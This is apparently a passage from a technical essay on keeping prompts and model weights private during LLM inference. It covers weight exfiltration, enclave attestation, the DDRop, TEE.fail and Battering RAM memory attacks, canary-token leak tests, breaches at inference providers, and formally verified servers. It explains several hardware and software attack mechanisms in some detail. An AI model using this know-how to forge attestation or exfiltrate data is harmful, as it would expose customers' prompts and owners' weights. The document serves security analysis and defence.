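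Ten pages are about 7,500 tokens. With verification, which limits the leak to 0.083 bits per token, the compressed theft in the first row would take almost 20 years instead of 188 days. Verification has no effect on the other rows until someone develops a similar check for images, speech and video. Until then, a provider can keep the language model's weights on separate servers that send out only text, and generate the other media elsewhere.

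Owners can try to make weights harder to compress, but further training for this purpose raised the compressed size by only 3% to 10%. They could also keep rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could undo much of the rearrangement for a single layer, but that restoring a whole model was much harder.

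They prefer a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when a copy was in use. Adding one to a layer takes about a tenth of a second, and they could still read all 128 bits of it after further training. A watermark can show an owner which server a stolen copy came from, but it doesn't prevent theft. They did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

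## Do secure enclaves and formal proofs close the remaining gaps?

Most of the defences described so far depend on the provider. Customers can't see whether a provider salts its caches, pads its packets or checks its replies, and an administrator can switch any of these off. Enclaves partly solve this because their hardware lets customers check which program a machine is running before they send it anything.

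### Checking a machine before trusting it

The processor encrypts an enclave's memory. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement, and signs a report that contains this hash. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This is attestation. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains how two more items tie the report to one connection: a random number that the customer has just chosen, and the enclave's encryption key. In simplified form,

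report = signature(measurement, random number, enclave's public key)

The customer's software checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one it expects, and makes sure the random number is the one it sent, so nobody can replay an old report. It then uses the enclave's key to set up an encrypted channel, so the operator can forward the prompt but can't read it.

jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, describe these checks in a journal app that sends text, images or audio to a model in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The app verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement of what the virtual machine booted, and separate evidence from the GPU. It refuses processors with outdated firmware. The expected values are part of the app's open-source release, so the company can't approve a different server program without visibly shipping a new version to everyone.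 If any check fails, the app sends nothing.

The model owner can rely on the same report. The owner encrypts the weights and leaves the key with a service that releases it only to approved enclaves. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* contrasts this with Kubernetes, the usual software for managing clusters, where a secrets broker relies on the cluster's control software to identify each program. Whoever runs that control software can therefore obtain the secrets. With attestation, the broker relies on the measurement instead. The weights can then be decrypted only on approved hardware running approved software, and a thief who copies the file from disk cannot use it.

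For the tax firm, this would solve the problem of whose computer runs WebTax. Once Bob and the firm had both approved the program on a machine, they could send their data to that machine without having to trust each other to run it.

A language model also needs a GPU, and NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode that extends the protection to GPU memory (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026, *When Agents Handle Secrets*). The GPU computes at nearly full speed in this mode, and most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the data that passes between it and the main processor. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*) measured an overhead below 7% for most typical requests, and almost none for larger models and longer texts, where transfers take up less of the total time. Forough and colleagues still list the overhead for very large models as an open problem. They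 put the overhead of cryptographic methods that need no special hardware at 100 to 10,000 times ordinary computation.

### Attacks on the hardware

Enclave vendors leave some attacks for others to deal with. Intel makes developers responsible for memory access patterns, which TDXRay and SparSEEty used to recover prompts from TDX machines. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) points out that AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP, its counterpart to TDX, does not fully cover attacks that use physical access.

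Researchers have since shown that physical attacks can be cheap. Each device below is an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | Memory type | What the device does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Swaps memory addresses | About $50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Listens to memory traffic | About $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Discards writes | Under $200 |

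Vendors omitted the guarantee that data in memory is current so that they could protect the large memories of cloud servers, and DDRop exploits this omission. The processor can check only that the data carries valid encryption. Suppose a memory location holds an encrypted 7 and the processor tries to overwrite it with a 0. If the interposer discards the write, the old 7 still decrypts correctly, and the processor later reads it as the current value.

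According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), researchers used DDRop to take over a virtual machine protected by TDX. Intel's trusted firmware writes empty entries when it sets up a new page table. DDRop discarded those writes, so the table kept data the attacker had left there. The attacker's own virtual machine could then read or change protected memory anywhere on the server. The researchers read a victim's memory this way, but only in TDX's default mode.

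They also overwrote the launch measurement, so a machine under the attacker's control could pass a customer's check as an approved one. The customer would then send the prompt to the attacker.

The attacker needs control of the server's software and a few moments at the machine. This rules out remote outsiders, but the machine's operator, whom enclaves are supposed to keep out, usually has both. An enclave therefore protects well against an administrator who only has a password, but poorly against one who can also open the case.

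Other attacks can spread the damage beyond one machine. Unmitigated Risk notes that TEE.fail extracts attestation keys, which let an attacker sign reports for an enclave that doesn't exist. If customers accept reports from any genuine chip, they are only as secure as the least well-guarded chip. Suppose each machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its key each year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one key leaks in a year is 63% among 10,000 machines but 1% among 100, so it helps to accept reports from as few machines as possible.

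An attacker may also redirect the customer to the wrong machine. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of protocols that combine attestation with TLS. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the team tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the TLS connection. None of them stopped an attack in which the customer verifies a legitimate server but encrypts data to a malicious one. The protocols check which software is running but do too little to check where it is running. The problem affected WhatsApp's service and others.

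Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind TEE.fail, says in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, "We don't know where the hardware is." Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in external logs. A large cloud company can also vouch that an enclave is inside one of its guarded data centres. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* treats this assurance as useful evidence, but warns that customers then have to trust the cloud company's verification service, which they can't inspect. This restores some of the trust in the operator that attestation was meant to remove.

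### Two million planted credentials

Many customers rely on a contract instead of an enclave. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to store prompts and answers after serving a request. From July to November 2026, HD Moore's team at the security company Dragos tested how well providers kept prompts private. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the team sent two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are fake secrets that raise an alarm when used.

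Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, describes the bait as passwords, web addresses, server names and keys for Amazon's cloud, each existing in only one place. If somebody tried one, the team knew which request had leaked. Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, the earliest in mid-July, and none knew until Dragos contacted them. Resellers had also read prompts in transit, and some prompts had reached companies that should never have received them. This happened even to requests marked ZDR.

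The method is a crude form of taint tracking. Ordinary labels disappear when data leaves the system that enforces them, but a unique password stays recognisable wherever it goes. A single use of it is strong evidence of a leak, while the absence of any use is much weaker evidence that there was none. If a provider handled 10,000 planted prompts and nobody used any of the passwords, the true rate of detectable misuse is probably below 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. But a company that quietly stored every prompt and never tried the passwords would produce the same result.

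OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many providers, acted within days. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider). Some of these removals were precautions, so not all 125 endpoints were proven to leak data. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It plans to run similar tests regularly and to look for providers that forward requests to third parties. It will restore an endpoint's ZDR status only after further checks.

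Other companies admitted to storing data they had promised not to keep. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) cites a disclosure by the office-software company Notion that Fireworks AI had retained data despite a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract. MiniMax acknowledged that its security system had saved links from prompts and opened them later, including links from requests that OpenRouter had marked as ZDR.

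In each of these leaks, someone with access to readable prompts copied them, without needing to measure timing or electromagnetic emissions. Such copying is probably a bigger danger to most customers than any of the timing attacks, although the canary test could detect only this kind of leak.

### When the enclave works and the service leaks

An enclave should prevent much of this copying, yet one of the providers that OpenRouter removed was apparently Phala, which sells only enclave-based inference. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, writes that the attacker got past Phala's outer defences through a monitoring dashboard that the enclave did not protect. The server behind it was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave. The hardware worked as designed, and Miller thinks it should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

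In August 2026, *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) found that a gateway operated by Phala ran a development image and built its program at startup from stored files. With this setup, the attestation measurement doesn't identify the exact program that will handle the prompts. An open-source developer had earlier reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software in a development mode.

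At NEAR AI, the fault lay inside the enclave. The company serves models with SGLang, whose function for updating weights can run incoming data as code. Operators are supposed to protect this function with a password, but Miller found that NEAR AI had never set one. A bug in the company's proxy let an outside request reach the function. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the attacker ran code on one inference server and could have watched requests there on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also reached other systems from that server and took the account details of about 100 users.

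The enclave can't prevent this, because it protects a program from the machine around it, not from the program's own faults. Myers and Liskov recommended giving authority over secrets only to a small routine, but when an enclave contains a whole serving engine, every feature of the engine can reach every prompt.

Venice, a reseller that passes encrypted prompts to such providers, had a different weakness. The customer's prompt was encrypted to the enclave, but the key for encrypting the answer was sent in an unencrypted header, which Venice's server rewrote on every request. An insider, or anyone who broke into the server, could have inserted their own key and read the answers. In terms of labels, the data was secure, but someone could have tampered with the list of permitted readers.

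Volunteers had examined these systems without finding the whole problem. One group noticed in August that SGLang's control functions at NEAR AI had no password, but it missed both the function that ran code and the bug in the proxy. Reviewers missed the flaw at Venice four times, and Miller says that one of those reviews was his own. He knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software underneath these services. Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's service more thoroughly before launch and found 28 issues. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and deliberately left the other eight, which were all low-severity or informational.

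Kang's team audited six enclave-based inference systems and found nine recurring classes of failure. In some cases, the customer's check passed even though the service was using a different model, or nobody had checked the text-generation settings. In others, there was no evidence that the attested processor and the attested GPU had worked on the same request. A dishonest operator could therefore show a genuine report from one GPU and do the work on another.

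### Which weights is it running?

A measurement describes a machine as it starts, but the server usually loads the weights later, so it can load the wrong model without changing the measurement. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave-based inference, publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, ties it to the server, and lets the customer's software check it on each request.

This also works when the weights are secret. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source server computes a hash of the weights it has loaded and includes it in the attestation evidence. An auditor tests the same weights inside another enclave and certifies, for example, how well they resist malicious instructions. The customer compares the server's hash with the hash of the audited weights, without seeing the weights themselves. The comparison is only as reliable as the server program that computed the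 hash, so that program has to be public.

Cryptographic proofs can show which model produced an answer without relying on an enclave. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each answer came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. At that overhead, a provider could prove a small sample of its answers, but hardly all of them. FlashProve would expose a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but not one that saves the prompts, because a company can run the committed model correctly and still keep a copy of them.

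### Proving what the server does with a prompt

Attestation has the same limitation. It shows which program is running, but not that the program keeps data inside the enclave. An approved server could answer correctly and also write every prompt to a log outside it. The customer would have to find that in the source code, and the reviews of NEAR AI and Venice show how easily a reader can miss such things.

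A formal proof can cover every possible run of a program. Chen, Chen and colleagues sought such a proof in *A Verified Confidential Computing as a Service Framework for Privacy Preservation*. They defined a requirement called Proof of Being Forgotten, under which a service must not leak a user's data to unauthorised parties and must clear the data when the task ends. Their framework uses the type system of the Rust programming language to make each task follow a fixed sequence of states. It is meant for enclave programs in general and was not designed for the caches and long numerical computations of a language model.

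Kang's project, Confine, applies proofs to inference itself through two systems. Verity is a service that the team designed so they could verify it, while Bastion proves a property of an existing program without changing the program.

Verity runs Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The proof shows that a successful reply depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that the reply returns through the encrypted channel of the customer who sent the request. It also covers creating worker processes and reusing private memory.

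Reused memory needs a proof of its own. Suppose Alice's request fills 500 places in the KV cache and Bob's next request needs only 300. The last 200 still hold results computed from Alice's medical record, so if a bug makes the server read all 500 for Bob, her data influences his answer. Tools that look for memory errors may miss this bug because all 500 places belong to the cache, which the program is allowed to read.

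Let *h* be everything the server has handled before and *r* the current request. For a fixed model, Verity's central property is

reply(*h*, *r*) = reply(*h′*, *r*) for all *h*, *h′* and *r*

This is noninterference between customers, as Goguen and Meseguer defined it, except that the observer sees only the content of successful replies. That leaves a small gap, because the equation would still hold if Alice's request used so much memory that Bob's failed, and Bob would learn from the failure that the server had been busy.

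The property also treats the model as an approved input, so it does not limit how much Bob can learn about the weights from the answers he receives. Releasing that information is still a declassification, subject to the limits in bits that apply to it.

Bastion concerns llama2.c, a compact program that runs Llama 2 models on an ordinary processor. Kang's team and Intrinsic Technologies proved that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files, and that it can write output only to one private pipe, a connection to another program. The program therefore can't log prompts or send them to a stranger over the network.

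The proof holds for any weights in the supported format (7-billion-parameter Llama 2). The owner can therefore keep the weights secret without weakening the customer's guarantee, and a supplier who tampers with them can't make the program write somewhere else. Trying to prove such a theorem would also have exposed a fault like NEAR AI's, since a server that can run an attacker's code can't satisfy it.

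Bastion's guarantee is close to what Lampson required of a confined program. It closes the storage channels he described, except the pipe. Bastion doesn't restrict what the program writes into the pipe, so on its own it would allow Alice's text to appear in Bob's answer if one process served both, but Verity rules this out.

| | Verity | Bastion |
|---|---|---|
| Program | A service designed for verification | llama2.c, unmodified |
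| Model | Qwen3-0.6B | Any weights in the Llama-2-7B format |
| What the proof establishes | Replies depend only on the current request and the approved model, and go to the right customer | The program changes no files and writes only to its own pipe |
| What that property leaves open | When a reply arrives, and whether it arrives at all | What the output contains, and when it appears |

### The assumptions behind the proofs

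Each proof covers only runs in which the processor and operating system behave as its model of the machine says. The program at the other end of Bastion's pipe must also be trustworthy. Attestation must then show that the server is running the program that the team verified, and the customer's software has to check this before it sends a prompt. DDRop attacks this step directly, because a forged measurement can make a program without the proven properties pass as the verified one.

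Ruling out timing leaks requires a separate argument. Kang discusses leaks through computation and memory access as part of Verity, but the equation above would still hold if Bob's reply came later whenever Alice had sent a long prompt. Bastion's property doesn't prevent timing leaks either, because a program that writes only to its pipe can still delay its tokens.

A program can leak data through its memory accesses even if it isn't designed to. For example, llama2.c splits a prompt into tokens using binary search over a sorted list of 32,000 entries. The memory locations it reads depend on the text, so an operator who can see them could follow the search much as TDXRay does. Preventing this would require an oblivious tokenizer, such as OTRO, and a constant-time proof for the rest of the program. The same applies to the branches in activation functions that leaked weights.

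Verifying an engine like vLLM is much harder than verifying a larger model. A larger model repeats the same operations with larger tables, and Bastion's proof already ignores the values of the weights. An engine like vLLM serves many customers at once, shares memory between them and spreads its work over several GPUs. The Batch Isolation Checker covers only one part of verifying such an engine, the model's graph.

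Proofs about GPU code are at an early stage. Sutter (2026) reports in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* that TensorLean proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct and exposed 38 bugs. It works on PTX, an intermediate language that NVIDIA's closed software still has to translate into instructions for the chip. Proving a kernel correct also doesn't necessarily show that it runs in constant time.

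Progress has been much faster for ordinary processors, largely because AI now writes the proofs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes how Anthropic and the company Theorem proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026) did the same for the library behind the messaging app Signal, with about 6.5 million lines of proof. A small program checks those lines automatically, so nobody has to read them, but people do have to trust about 26,000 lines that define what the processor does and what "secure" means.

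Both projects worked on machine code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) also presents a machine-code proof, which covers a complete Linux program, including its standard library. Proofs of machine code don't have to assume that the compiler is free of bugs. With tools like these, a proof of ZDR for a simple but useful server seems within reach. The 26,000 lines would then deserve most of the scrutiny, since a proof can't protect against a leak that its definition of security leaves out.

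### Deploy now, or wait?

In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer enclave-based inference through their ordinary developer interfaces. It judged that the underlying technology was ready for production and that providers could comply if a regulator required enclave-based inference within two or three years. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published designs, and according to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

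*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes a service Cohere already sells, which gives each customer a separate deployment inside an enclave. Because customers don't share a server, they also can't read each other's prompts through its batches or caches. Cohere plans to publish the complete serving software so that outside auditors can check whether it logs or exports data. Publication makes such a check possible but may not be enough, since NEAR AI's software was also public.

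Critics think secure enclaves are built on the wrong hardware. Unmitigated Risk argues that the industry took hardware meant for other purposes and put it in the cloud because it was available. Intel designed SGX, for instance, to enforce copy protection on desktop computers. Researchers have documented the resulting gaps for a decade, and companies have kept deploying the hardware despite them. On this view, the attacks of 2025 and 2026 were to be expected, and more patches won't change much.

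The critics are right that a valid attestation report is poor evidence of ZDR. Their argument is less convincing as a reason to return to ordinary servers, where an administrator, or a thief with an administrator's password, can read every prompt without touching the hardware. NEAR AI's attacker needed two separate faults to reach confidential requests, and DDRop requires somebody to stand next to the machine. The November incidents also don't show that enclave-based services leak more often than others. Miller notes that such services were overrepresented among the three that OpenRouter removed, but three services are too few to estimate a rate.

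For a customer worried about curious staff or stolen passwords, an enclave is worth an overhead of a few percent, provided that the customer's own software checks the enclave's attestation evidence and the operator has turned off any developer mode. Under the same conditions, an enclave also protects the model owner by preventing administrators from copying the weights out of memory. Neither the customer nor the model owner should rely on it against a state that can send technicians into the data centre.

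For a customer with that kind of opponent, computing on encrypted data is becoming a real alternative. In *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, De Poorter (2026) announced a system that runs an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without the provider seeing the prompt or the answer. It produces two tokens per second, so a 500-token answer takes a little over four minutes. That is too slow for a chatbot but acceptable for a question about a merger. The system is meant to protect only the customer's data, so an owner who wants to hide the weights from the operator still needs an enclave.
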